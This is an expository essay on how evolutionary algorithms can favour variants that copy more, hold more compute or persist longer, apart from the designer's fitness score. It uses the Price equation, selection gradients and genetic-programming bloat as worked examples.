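# Designer-specified fitness and implicit selection for replication and resource capture

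## Fitness as a score and fitness as a count of copies

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods in which a computer keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies some with small random changes while discarding others. The candidates may be strings of bits, computer programs, neural networks or the written instructions of a language-model agent. In most applications, a designer writes a rule, which computer scientists call a fitness function, that gives each candidate a score, and the computer copies the candidates with the highest scores. Biologists use "fitness" differently, for the number of offspring an organism leaves or can expect to leave. In evolutionary computation the two measures usually agree, because the designer has arranged for high-scoring candidates to be copied more. They differ when a candidate multiplies for a reason that isn't part of the designer's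 rule.

A *variant* is one heritable version of a program, model, prompt or genome in such a population. A *lineage* is a variant and all the copies descended from it.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Discussions of selection in any medium usually start from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin drew from Darwin in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The members of a population differ (variation). Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population changes.

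The conditions allow inheritance through chromosomes or culture, and any cause of unequal reproduction will do. Resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides sooner than the other, it becomes a growing share of the total. The conditions don't require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the mutant molecules replicated faster than the original and took over the mixture. Spiegelman's group chose the experimental conditions, but nobody ranked the molecules. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, twenty minutes of unchecked growth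 raise the ratio of mutant to original about thirty-five-fold.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable for natural selection to cause evolution. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. For heredity, he requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from the two generations, so selection can work even when copying is imprecise.

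### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

The best-known form of evolutionary computation is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland and his students developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes its basic loop. A population of 100 programs for sorting lists of numbers can illustrate it.

1. Scoring: the designer's test code runs every program on 50 lists and records how many lists it sorts correctly.
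2. Deleting: the algorithm removes the 50 programs with the lowest scores.
3. Copying: the algorithm makes one copy of each program that remains.
4. Varying: the algorithm changes a few symbols in the new copies and goes back to the first step.

Other versions of the loop copy each program in direct proportion to its score, or to a rescaled score. In all of them, the programs play no part in their own reproduction. Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, a system of self-copying programs, described the candidates in such algorithms as data structures with no mechanism for replication, which the simulator copies if they survive the selection phase.

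The *designer's score* is the number a designer computes for each variant to decide which ones to copy, here the number of lists out of 50. *Realised fitness* is the number of copies a variant has at the next count, including itself if it survives. In the generation just described, it is 2 for every program in the upper half and 0 for every one in the lower half.

A score is assigned before any copying happens, whereas realised fitness can be counted only afterwards. Mattiussi and Floreano (2003), in *Viability Evolution*, describe this difference as a reversal of the direction of causation. Biologists measure reproductive success and call the measurement fitness, while evolutionary algorithms start from an assigned value and try to make expected reproductive success match it. They add that the reversal does not in itself alter how the frequencies of types change over time, which is right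 as long as the algorithm achieves that match. If anything else in the system affects which programs multiply, the assigned and counted values will differ.

*Explicit selection* means differences in realised fitness that come from the designer's score. *Implicit selection* means heritable differences in realised fitness that come from anything else. Suppose two programs each sort 48 lists and the rule gives each two places in the next round, but one program and its descendants regularly get three. The third place is due to implicit selection. If a disk error had produced the extra copy, the descendants would not have inherited an advantage, so it would not count as implicit selection.

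The definition of realised fitness involves two choices, and Godfrey-Smith's problem cases show why they matter. One is to count at a fixed time. He imagines two types that both split into exactly two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Offspring per parent are equal, so a definition in those terms registers no difference at all. The growth factor per day, λ, comes from the equation

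1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x),

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x in days and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For the quick type λ is 2, and for the slow type it is √2, or about 1.41. After two days a single quick individual has four descendants and a slow one has two.

The other choice is to count survivors. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which nobody reproduces and one type simply dies faster. He concludes that culling alone is at most a fragment of evolution by natural selection, but allows that the boundary is vague. The case for counting survivors is stronger for programs, because an old program that keeps its place takes up the same room as a new copy would and can still be copied in the next round.

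### Where the distinction comes from

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with animal and plant breeders. He distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite aim, from unconscious selection, in which owners breed from their best animals and over many generations change the breed without meaning to. King Charles's spaniel was one of his examples. Unconscious selection is the instructive case for anyone who evolves programs, because the owners controlled which dogs had puppies but did not foresee what the breed would become.

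Natural selection needs no breeder. Mattiussi and Floreano retrace the argument. Wild populations, like domestic ones, contain much heritable variation. They could grow exponentially, but their numbers stay roughly stable, so most offspring must die, and heritable traits that improve the odds of survival will spread. The analogy with breeding fails at one point, because a breeder can rank animals before mating them, while in nature so many circumstances affect survival that an observer can hardly rank individuals except by counting their offspring afterwards.

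The physicist Norman Packard introduced the contrast to computing in 1989, calling the two sides extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, define extrinsic adaptation as having an explicitly specified goal and intrinsic adaptation as having none. In their model, simulated "bugs" move about a grid and eat. They use up food with every step and by staying alive, reproduce when their store of food is large enough, and disappear when it reaches zero. The code never computes a fitness score for a bug. Mitchell and Forrest make the same distinction using the terms "exogenous" and "endogenous".

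Selection can remain extrinsic even when its target moves. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor discusses an experiment by Daniel Hillis, who evolved sorting programs alongside the lists that tested them. Hillis rewarded programs for sorting the lists and lists for defeating the programs. The resulting sorters were better and faster than those evolved against a fixed set of tests. Taylor still places the experiment near the extrinsic end because Hillis set the rules for both populations.

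These older pairs of terms mostly classify whole systems, whereas explicit and implicit selection, as defined above, classify the causes of copying, so both can occur in one population at once.

Mattiussi and Floreano's own proposal moves in that direction by separating selection, which ranks individuals against each other, from elimination, which tests each individual alone. Darwin had both in mind when he wrote that two hungry dogs struggle with each other over food and that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against the drought. In their algorithm, a selection function ranks the individuals for reproduction, and a separate viability check removes every individual that falls outside set limits. An electronic amplifier, for instance, must meet its specifications for cost, gain and noise, but nobody has to combine the three into one number. A last step discards some "unlucky" individuals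 at random to keep the population from growing too large. Mattiussi and Floreano decline to call their ranking function "fitness", because fitness in the biologist's sense now results from the ranking and the check together. The designer still sets the viability limits, so in the terms used here the check is a pass-or-fail score and belongs to explicit selection.

Godfrey-Smith argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. He is right about the arithmetic of reproduction, which is the same whatever causes the copying. But a designer also cares what causes it, because only copies made on the basis of the score serve the purpose the designer wrote it for.

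### Three ways to gain without scoring higher

The most direct way for a program to gain is to copy itself more. A program whose text contains a second call to the copying routine leaves two copies where its neighbours leave one. Lewontin's quick-dividing bacteria and the fast RNA molecules gained in this way. How much programs can gain like this depends on where the copying machinery sits. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, observes that if the surrounding system does the copying, every configuration will, other things being equal, reproduce as well as any other. Selection can then act only if configurations differ in some other property, such as stability, his first example. A designer who takes the copying routine out of the programs therefore prevents much of the gain from extra copying, but programs can still gain in other ways.

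A variant can also gain through a larger *compute share*, the part of the processor time or worker slots that its lineage holds. On a machine that divides its time equally among running processes, a program that starts nine extra processes gets ten times the time of a program that starts none. Taylor notes in *Creativity in Evolution* that individuals in several artificial-life systems compete for memory or processor time because they need it to survive and propagate. A lineage with more processor time makes more copies if copying uses that time, but the extra time may bring no copies if the designer's algorithm does all the copying elsewhere. If every copy occupies exactly one slot, a lineage's share of slots equals its share of copies.

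The remaining way is longer *persistence*, meaning that a variant stays in the population for more time before the system removes or overwrites it. If the deletion routine considers only programs that have finished their test, a program that never finishes stays indefinitely. Lewontin gives a similar example from chemistry, Alexander Oparin's theory of the origin of life, in which droplets of large molecules grew, divided and broke down at rates that depended on their composition. Compositions that broke down less readily replaced others.

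### One poor program, five causes

A bad program can become common without any implicit selection. Suppose the designer of the 100 sorting programs wants them to handle lists of any length, but tests them on 50 fixed lists of 20 numbers each. In each round, the algorithm randomly draws 100 parents, with odds proportional to score, and copies a parent each time it is drawn. One program, P, fails on most long lists, yet some rounds later 60 of the 100 programs are copies of P. This could have happened in at least five different ways.

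P may score higher because its text contains a stored table of the answers to the 50 test lists, which is *proxy failure*. In that case, P scores 50 while the others score 40, and the algorithm copies it more often because of its higher score. All the selection here is explicit, and the fault lies in the test.

In a *correlated response*, one trait changes because selection acts on another trait that varies with it. P again scores 50 against 40, but this time because it has a better comparison routine. The same code happens to contain a memory limit that makes the program crash on long lists, and every copy inherits both. Godfrey-Smith describes the general case, in which a useful trait X and an inert trait Z occur in the same individuals and both become more common, but natural selection acts only on X. Here the memory limit is the inert trait. P would still score 50 without it, whereas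 a P that had gamed the test would lose its points if its stored answers were removed.

P may have been lucky, which biologists call *drift*. All 100 programs, including P, score 40, so the lottery gives them equal odds. Chance alone will eventually leave only one program's descendants, and each program has a 1 in 100 chance of being that one.

With *mutation bias*, the variation step keeps producing P. Suppose that P scores 40 and the others score 50, but the most common copying error turns 12 per cent of the copies of better programs into P. If u is that error rate and s is P's proportional shortfall in score, P's share settles at u/s, which is 0.12/0.20, or 60 per cent. Selection reduces P's share in every round, and five or six new copies of P from better parents make up the loss. Godfrey-Smith's closest example, which he takes from Robert Brandon, is a population in which individuals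 with more of a trait leave more offspring and the trait is strongly heritable (0.74), yet the average never changes because offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents.

In the last history, which shows implicit selection, P copies faster. It scores 40 against 50, as under mutation bias, but its text contains an instruction that reruns the copying routine half the time, so each time P is drawn in the lottery it yields 1.5 copies on average. The algorithm then trims the population at random back to 100. Relative to the others, P grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 per round, and at that average rate a single copy grows to more than 60 per cent of the population after 28 rounds. By then the mean score has fallen from about 50 to 44, although the designer rewarded high scores throughout. It also falls to 44 under mutation bias, so the cause cannot be identified from a falling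 average.

The designer can tell the five apart by changing one thing at a time and running the population again:

| Cause | New 20-number lists every round | Equal odds whatever the score | No mutation | Reruns that start with ten copies of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy failure | P declines | P stops spreading | P still spreads | P spreads nearly every time |
| Correlated response | P still spreads | P stops spreading | P still spreads | P spreads nearly every time |
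| Drift | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | P takes over about one time in ten |
| Mutation bias | P stays common | P becomes commoner still | P declines | P becomes common every time |
| Implicit selection | P still spreads | P spreads faster | P still spreads | P spreads nearly every time |

Interventions of this kind help distinguish selection from drift, which counting copies alone cannot do. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed dividing each individual's realised fitness into an expected value and a deviation from it, and attributing the first to selection and the second to drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that an outcome can match its expected value by accident. In his view, a change is a case of selection on a trait if differences in the trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction. Removing the suspected cause is a direct way to test this.

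A designer who cannot repeat the run can still use a record of every program's parent to distinguish mutation bias from implicit selection, the two cases that look most alike. When P fills 60 of the 100 places, each P would leave an average of 0.91 copies under mutation bias, and each better sorter 1.14. Under implicit selection, each P would leave an average of 1.07 copies, and each better sorter 0.89.

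## When implicit selection outweighs the designer's score

A designer who records every program's parent can use the Price equation to divide any change in the average score into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. The equation does not identify which trait caused the selection. To separate the score from other causes, the designer also needs a regression method that biologists use for traits that vary together.

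### The Price equation

Price (1970) published the formula in *Selection and Covariance*, a short note in *Nature* about gene frequencies, and remarked that it also covers selection without genes. Suppose students with higher IQs are likelier to pass a course, and nobody's IQ changes along the way. The equation then gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter the course and those who complete it. Its full form is

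change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

Here z is any numerical trait, w is a variant's realised fitness, and w̄ is the population average of w. Δz is the average z of a variant's copies minus the variant's own z, and E is the average over all parents.

Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls this part of the equation the selection term. The transmission term, E(w Δz)/w̄, is the average change in the trait from parents to their copies, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves. It is zero if copying is faithful.

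A parent contributes w copies whose average trait is z + Δz, so the average over all copies is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄, where E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z. This derivation doesn't depend on how the copying works. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives the equation multiplied through by w̄, and mentions uses ranging from the evolution of cooperation to the selection of music loops. Survivors count towards w, as they do in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, so longer persistence raises w just as extra copying does.

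When the sorting program P fills 60 of the 100 places, the mean score is 44. Under mutation bias, each P leaves 0.91 copies and each better program leaves 1.14, so the selection term is +0.55 points. But the copies that turn into P lose 10 points each, which makes the transmission term −0.55, and the mean stays at 44. Under implicit selection, each P leaves 1.07 copies and each better program leaves 0.89, so the selection term is −0.43. The transmission term is zero, and the mean falls to about 43.6.

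The division between the two terms is partly a convention. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* pairs a parent's fitness with its offspring's trait instead of its own, and averages the changes without weighting them. Mutation bias in the example then gives terms of +0.48 and −0.48. The total is the same in both versions, and the terms also match when copying is faithful.

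*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) applies the equation to evolutionary algorithms, with the score itself as z, to separate the contribution of the selection step from the contributions of the steps that vary the candidates. Selected candidates keep their parents' scores until the algorithm varies them, so the selection step contributes only to the covariance. But the covariance can include more than the selection step, because extra copies that a program makes for itself also count toward it. A designer who finds a negative covariance knows that low scorers left more copies, but still has to find out why.

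### Selection on two traits at once

Until the early 1980s, field biologists typically measured selection one trait at a time, as Svensson (2023) recounts in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced multiple regression to measure it on several traits together. From here on, s stands for the designer's score and r for one unscored trait, such as the number of times a program reruns the copying routine. The regression fits

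w / w̄ = 1 + β_s (s − s̄) + β_r (r − r̄) + e

to the whole population. The coefficient β_s is the difference in relative fitness that goes with one more point of score among variants with the same r. Likewise, β_r is the difference that goes with one more unit of r among variants with the same score. Biologists call these coefficients selection gradients. The remainder e holds luck and everything else, and the fitting method makes it uncorrelated with s and r.

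If copying is faithful, the change in the mean score is just the selection term, Cov(w, s)/w̄. Putting the regression in place of w/w̄ gives

change in mean s = β_s Var(s) + β_r Cov(s, r).

β_s Var(s), the gradient times the variance of the score, is the gain from explicit selection. β_r Cov(s, r) is the side effect of implicit selection on the score. It is zero if r makes no difference to copying, or if r does not vary with the score. The relation between traits and copying need not be a straight line for the sum to come out right. Gardner makes this point for a single trait, where the slope of the best-fitting line times the variance gives the selection term exactly, however badly the line fits the individual points.

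Lande and Arnold's data show selection on one trait cancelling selection on another. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 pentatomid bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. Holsinger (2017) works through the numbers in *Selection on multiple characters*. The survivors' average thorax was 0.06 standard deviations smaller than that of the whole sample. Yet among bugs that were alike in the other measurements, a larger thorax improved the chance of survival, with a gradient of +0.58 per standard deviation. The gradient for wings was −0.74, and the correlation between wing and thorax was 0.71, so selection for smaller wings reduced thorax size by 0.74 × 0.71, or 0.53. Selection on two other body measurements reduced it by a further 0.12. If a breeder had been scoring the bugs on thorax size, the average score would not have risen, even though a larger thorax helped them survive. Holsinger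 does not mark the −0.06 as statistically significant, so the data are better evidence that the gain was cancelled than that it was reversed.

Such conflicts are not the rule. *The influence of genetic architecture on responses to selection under drought* reports that in rice, direct selection and selection through correlated traits acted in the same direction on almost every trait, except mass per seed. Correlations can also help. Holsinger describes Arnold's study of garter snakes in California, where inland populations have more vertebrae than coastal ones in both body and tail. The two counts share genetic variation, and by Arnold's method, selection on the body accounts for 49 per cent of the difference in tail vertebrae. That figure assumes that the genetic covariances stayed constant and that selection, rather than drift, separated the populations.

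The experiments in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* show why the two gradients need different treatment. When the experimenters chose plants by height, they could compute the gradient from their own choices, as the difference in mean height between the selected plants and all plants, divided by the variance in height. When bumblebees or hoverflies pollinated the plants, the experimenters had no selection rule to use, so they had to estimate the gradients by regressing each plant's relative seed count on its measurements and scents. Similarly, a designer knows the scoring rule but has to estimate β_r from the record of copies.

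### The override condition

An *override* is a case in which implicit selection lowers the average score although the algorithm rewards the score. To compare the two kinds of selection, it helps to measure both traits in standard deviations, σ_s and σ_r. The product β_s σ_s is then the gain in relative fitness from one standard deviation more of score, and β_r σ_r is the same for r. If ρ is the correlation between s and r, the covariance is ρ σ_s σ_r, and dividing the earlier formula by σ_s gives

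change in mean s, in units of σ_s = β_s σ_s + ρ β_r σ_r.

When both gradients are positive and ρ is negative, the mean score falls if

β_r σ_r |ρ| > β_s σ_s.

Because |ρ| cannot exceed 1, selection on a single unscored trait can override selection on the score only if it is stronger.

In this example, β_s σ_s = 0.10 and β_r σ_r = 0.30. The first value fits a lottery with odds proportional to score, in which programs sort 40 lists on average with a standard deviation of 4. Each extra list raises a program's odds by 1/40 of the average, so one standard deviation raises them by 4/40, or 10 per cent. The second value means that a program with an average score and an r one standard deviation above the mean leaves 30 per cent more copies than average.

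| Correlation ρ | Change in mean score per generation | Change in mean r per generation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.05 σ_s | +0.25 σ_r |
| −0.2 | +0.04 σ_s | +0.28 σ_r |
| 0 | +0.10 σ_s | +0.30 σ_r |
| +0.2 | +0.16 σ_s | +0.32 σ_r |

The two kinds of selection cancel out at ρ = −1/3. At −0.2 the score still rises, but implicit selection removes 60 per cent of the progress that scoring alone would have brought. At +0.2 the score rises faster than it would under scoring alone. For language-model agents, one such correlation is between accuracy and the number of tokens an agent uses.

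At ρ = 0 the score improves at its full rate while r climbs three times as fast, and a designer who plots only the score will not notice the rise in r. Sometimes this rise is welcome. Many parallel algorithms favour candidates that take less time to test, and *Asynchronous Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* uses this tendency to reward the more efficient of two equally good solutions. But if r were the amount of memory a program occupies, the same rise would be unwelcome, because programs would take up more and more memory.

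Designers can raise the threshold by selecting more strongly on the score. If an algorithm deletes the lower half of a population and doubles the upper half, and the scores follow a bell curve, β_s σ_s is about 0.80. An unscored trait worth 0.30 could not override the score in that case, whatever the correlation.

These figures can't simply be multiplied by the number of generations, because selection changes the variances and the correlation on which the next generation's figures depend. At ρ = −0.5, the mean would fall by a full standard deviation over twenty generations if the loss stayed the same in each. According to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the equation in its most abstract form lacks the information to follow several rounds of selection, so a longer forecast needs a model of the particular population.

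### A race between two variants

The simplest such model has two variants, each of which copies itself faithfully at a constant rate. Suppose that A scores 50 and leaves 1.2 copies a generation, while B scores 40 and leaves 1.5 because it reruns the copying routine. These figures already include whatever A gains from its better score. The ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 in each generation. If B starts as 1 per cent of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, and it reaches 1 to 1 after

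ln 99 / ln 1.25 ≈ 20.6

generations, or about 21. The result is the same in a population with a fixed number of places, provided that the algorithm removes the surplus at random.

A designer who watches the average score sees most of the decline late. After ten generations, B has less than 9 per cent of the population and the mean has slipped from 49.9 to 49.1. After thirty, B has 89 per cent and the mean is 41.1. The race is also an extreme case of the override condition. With only two variants, the better scorer is always the poorer copier, so ρ is −1 and the stronger kind of selection determines which variant spreads. No regression can separate the two gradients, because s and r never vary independently, so the designer would have to switch off the reruns and see whether B still spreads.

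A *gate* is a check that every new copy must pass before it joins the population. Suppose the system always deletes B at the end of a generation, but B first makes 10 copies of itself, each of which passes the gate with probability q. B's realised fitness is then 10q, so B outgrows A, whose fitness is 1.2, only if q exceeds 0.12. At q = 0.15, B outgrows A exactly as before, although the gate stops 85 per cent of B's copies. When q is between 0.10 and 0.12, B still becomes more numerous, but A grows faster, so B's share shrinks.

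B outcompetes A when its pass rate exceeds 1.2 divided by the number of copies it attempts. If B attempts 100 copies, it needs a pass rate above only 1.2 per cent, and if it attempts 1,000, above only 0.12 per cent. A gate with a fixed error rate therefore fails once a variant makes enough attempts, and the descendants of B that make more attempts will spread among B's other descendants. Limiting the number of attempts is more dependable. If each B can submit only one copy before it is deleted, B's fitness cannot exceed 1, and it loses to A even if the gate passes every copy. These thresholds assume that A's copies always pass. If the gate wrongly rejects half of them, A's fitness drops to 0.6, and a B that attempts 10 copies needs a pass rate above only 6 per cent.

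### Does implicit selection always arise?

Biologists who run selection experiments expect unplanned selection wherever reproduction is uneven. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* contrasts artificial selection, where the investigator knows the target, with natural selection in the laboratory, where any feature that raises fitness should become more common. The corresponding claim for programs is that implicit selection arises whenever variants differ in copying, compute share or persistence. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

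1. Some variants make more copies, hold a larger compute share or persist longer than others.
2. The difference changes how many copies a variant has at the next count.
3. It does so even among variants with the same score.
4. Copies inherit the trait that causes the difference.

If all four are true, implicit selection is present by definition. On its own, it raises the average r by β_r Var(r) per generation. The average can still fall if r covaries negatively with the score and explicit selection is strong enough, which is the override condition with s and r swapped.

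An argument this close to a definition can still be useful, though it may seem empty. Van Veelen and colleagues made that complaint about the Price equation, comparing it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner, who reports the joke, replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that, and that the equation defines selection without predicting how much of it there will be. The four premises likewise identify what a designer should measure. The claim as usually worded contains only the first premise, and each of the other three can fail.

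The second premise holds directly for extra copying, and it holds for persistence because survivors count. It is doubtful for compute share, since processor time matters only if it leads to copies. Asynchronous evolutionary algorithms, which give each processor a new candidate as soon as it finishes the last one, are a good test. Singh, Lyu and Desell (2026), in *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction*, describe an "implicit selection pressure" in these algorithms towards neural networks that are quick to evaluate, however well they predict. Karns and Desell (2025), in *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, simulated a search with two equally good solutions, one in a region where candidates took longer to evaluate. In a million runs per condition, they confirmed an earlier finding by Scott and De Jong that the search favours the faster region.

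However, when Scott and De Jong gave every candidate the same score, they found no bias towards fast candidates. The equation for the growth factor λ may explain why. A lineage that only replaces itself has λ = 1 whether its generations last a minute or an hour. Speed is an advantage only when a lineage is growing, and in these algorithms lineages grow because they score well. A difference in speed alone therefore doesn't satisfy the second premise.

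Differences in copying may also not be inherited, as when a disk error produces an extra copy. Lande and Arnold distinguish selection, which acts within a generation whatever its genetic basis, from the evolutionary response, which requires inheritance. Svensson explains that the response for a single trait is R = h²S, where S is the change that selection produces within the generation and h² is the heritable share of the trait's variance. For an advantage that comes from a disk error, h² is zero, and so is the response. Partial inheritance weakens implicit selection but does not eliminate it. *Copying fidelity* is the chance that a copy keeps the traits that made its parent succeed. In the race above, B makes 1.5 copies, but the number that are still B is 1.5 times the fidelity, so B outgrows A only if the fidelity is above 0.80.

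This objection can also work against the designer, because part of the score may be luck. Suppose that half the variance in scores comes from random variation in the tests that is unrelated to r and not inherited. The gain from explicit selection then halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, while the side effect of selection on r stays the same. At ρ = −0.2, the rise of 0.04 σ_s a generation becomes a fall of 0.01 σ_s. Implicit selection can therefore outweigh the score more easily when tests are noisy, and running every program on more lists reduces this risk.

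Another objection is that the score may fully determine copying. This is correct for an algorithm that gives every program in the upper half two places and every program in the lower half none, because programs with equal scores leave equal numbers of copies. The third premise is then false, β_r is zero, and r can change only through a correlated response, drift or mutation. A designer should still check that the running system matches the rule, because unfinished tests, failed deletions or copies made outside the selection step would each cause programs with equal scores to leave different numbers of copies.

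One check for an override uses a result from *Selection Gradients, the Opportunity for Selection, and the Coefficient of Determination* (Moorad and Wade, 2013). The share of the variance in relative fitness that a trait accounts for equals its gradient multiplied by its total change under selection. With both traits measured in standard deviations, the example at ρ = −0.5 gives 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 for r and 0.10 × −0.05 = −0.005 for the score. If the score's gradient is positive, a negative product indicates an override.

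Regression can be misleading here, though. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports an experiment in which researchers bred fish for large or small size and kept only mature fish as parents in every line. The estimated gradient on maturity was positive in the small line but negative in the large line, where it was −0.55 per standard deviation, compared with 1.39 for size. The researchers attribute the negative sign to the correlation between size and the probability of maturity. A similar problem arises when a rule keeps the upper half of scores. Selection is then a step function of the score, and an unscored trait that follows the step more closely than the score does will get its own gradient even though it has no effect on copying. Comparing only variants with identical scores avoids the problem.

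Finally, a run may end before implicit selection has made much difference. A designer who stops the race after ten generations has lost less than one point of average score. If B's copying advantage were 5 per cent instead of 25, it would need 94 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it would need 462. A variant that starts as a single copy may not last that long. If the number of copies varies randomly, as the number of wins does in a large lottery, even B with an advantage of 25 per cent dies out by chance about 63 per cent of the time.

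Implicit selection also can't favor a variant until that variant appears. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* describes an experiment in which researchers selected highly inbred worms for larger or smaller bodies over 48 generations. The worms started with practically no genetic differences, so any response had to come from new mutations. Small size evolved rapidly, but large size did not evolve at all. These constraints limit how far implicit selection gets in a given number of generations, but programs can run generations quickly. If a generation takes one minute, 462 generations take less than eight hours.

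## Implicit selection where every variant is scored

An algorithm that gives equal numbers of places to programs with equal scores seems to leave no room for implicit selection. But the score determines only how often the algorithm chooses a program to copy. The number of working copies at the next count also depends on the copying itself:

working copies = times chosen × copies made per choice × copying fidelity.

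A variant can become more common through either of the last two factors without scoring better. In genetic programming and among self-copying programs, some variants spread because fewer of their copies break. In phage display, a laboratory method for screening viruses, some variants spread because they multiply faster.

### Effective fitness in genetic programming

Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary computation in which the candidates are computer programs, usually of variable length. It varies them mainly by crossover, which cuts a block of code out of each of two parents and swaps the blocks. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) recorded the effects of these swaps early in a run. Most often the program became much worse, and the next most common result was no change.

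Many swaps change nothing because evolved programs contain a lot of inactive code, such as an instruction that adds x − x, or a block that runs only if 2 is less than 1. Nordin and Banzhaf borrow the word *intron* from biology for code that doesn't affect a program's behaviour on any of the test cases. A swap inside a block that never runs does no harm, so a program with a lot of inactive code is less likely to be damaged by a swap.

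They put this into a formula for a program's expected share of the next generation:

next share ≈ present share × (f / f̄) × (1 − p_c × (C_e / C_a) × p_d).

Here f is the program's score and f̄ is the population average. The chance that a chosen program undergoes crossover is p_c. C_e is the length of its active code and C_a its total length, so C_e/C_a is the chance that the swap hits active code. The last symbol, p_d, is the chance that such a hit makes the program worse. The formula slightly underestimates the share, because crossovers between other programs occasionally recreate a lost one. Multiplying the score by the final bracket gives the program's *effective fitness*:

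f_e = f × (1 − p_c × (C_e / C_a) × p_d).

Three sorting programs, tested on 50 lists, illustrate the formula with invented values of p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.75.

| Program | Score | Active instructions | All instructions | Chance of damage | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 54% | 23.0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 200 | 13.5% | 34.6 |
| C | 45 | 20 | 30 | 45% | 24.8 |

B sorts ten fewer lists than A, but four-fifths of its code is inactive. The ratio of intact Bs to intact As grows about 1.5-fold per generation, so B would go from a 1 per cent share to matching A in about 11 generations. If the designer counted damaged offspring as well, the scores alone would determine how many offspring each program had, and the damage would appear in the Price equation's transmission term.

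C is a version of A that has lost a 20-instruction block worth five lists. It still has a higher effective fitness than A because its remaining code is less likely to be disrupted. Nordin and Banzhaf point out that a program can spread by losing a long block of working code that adds only moderately to its score. They call this an undesired phenomenon in most training situations.

Protection from damaging crossover matters most once programs' scores stop differing much. Nordin and Banzhaf evolved 2,000 programs to reproduce a polynomial at ten points. To find inactive instructions, they replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checked whether the output changed. Between generations 2 and 7, scores improved rapidly and lengths changed little. Then the active code became shorter, and after that total length grew exponentially while the active part stayed small. Damaging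 crossovers became less frequent after generation 15. Most of the code in the population came to do nothing, but the average score kept improving throughout, so implicit selection did not override selection for the designed score.

The obvious remedy is to penalise length. When Nordin and Banzhaf subtracted a moderate, constant penalty from the score, the inactive code disappeared after some generations, but the run also failed to reach an optimal solution. Under a tight limit on length, a program that has reached the limit can become a smaller target only by shortening its active code. This sometimes sped up the search, but the population often settled on programs too short to solve the problem. Nordin and Banzhaf therefore suggest varying the penalty during a run, for instance by raising it towards the end.

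Removing inactive code can also prevent wrong answers on untested inputs. Suppose the task is to square a number, and a program returns x × x when x is below 4 and 0 otherwise. The program gets a perfect score if the tests use only the numbers 0 to 3, because the second branch never runs, but it gives wrong answers for 4 and above.

### A rival explanation of code growth

Programmers call this growth in length *bloat*. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, studied it in programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food, and their explanation does not depend on protection. Late in a run, the search rarely finds improvements and mostly finds programs that score the same as existing ones. Many more long programs than short ones produce a given behaviour, so the equal-scoring programs the search finds tend to be longer.

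Suppose a program has ten instructions, all of them necessary, and the language also contains an instruction that does nothing. Adding one do-nothing instruction gives 11 possible versions of the program, and adding ten gives 184,756. All of these versions score the same as the original, whereas removing any instruction from the original lowers its score.

If protection is responsible for bloat, then bloat results from implicit selection, because longer programs leave more intact copies than shorter ones with the same score. In Langdon and Poli's explanation, longer programs have no such advantage, and bloat results from mutation bias, because the variation step produces long programs more often.

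A companion paper, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998), compares runs with and without selection on the score, using mutation to vary the programs, and concludes that selection causes the growth. This rules out the idea that the variation step lengthens programs regardless of selection. It does not settle whether programs grow because longer ones are better protected from harmful changes or because there are more long working programs than short ones. Both explanations predict that growth will stop without selection, because broken programs then reproduce as well as working ones. Protection therefore has no value, and nothing keeps the search among working programs.

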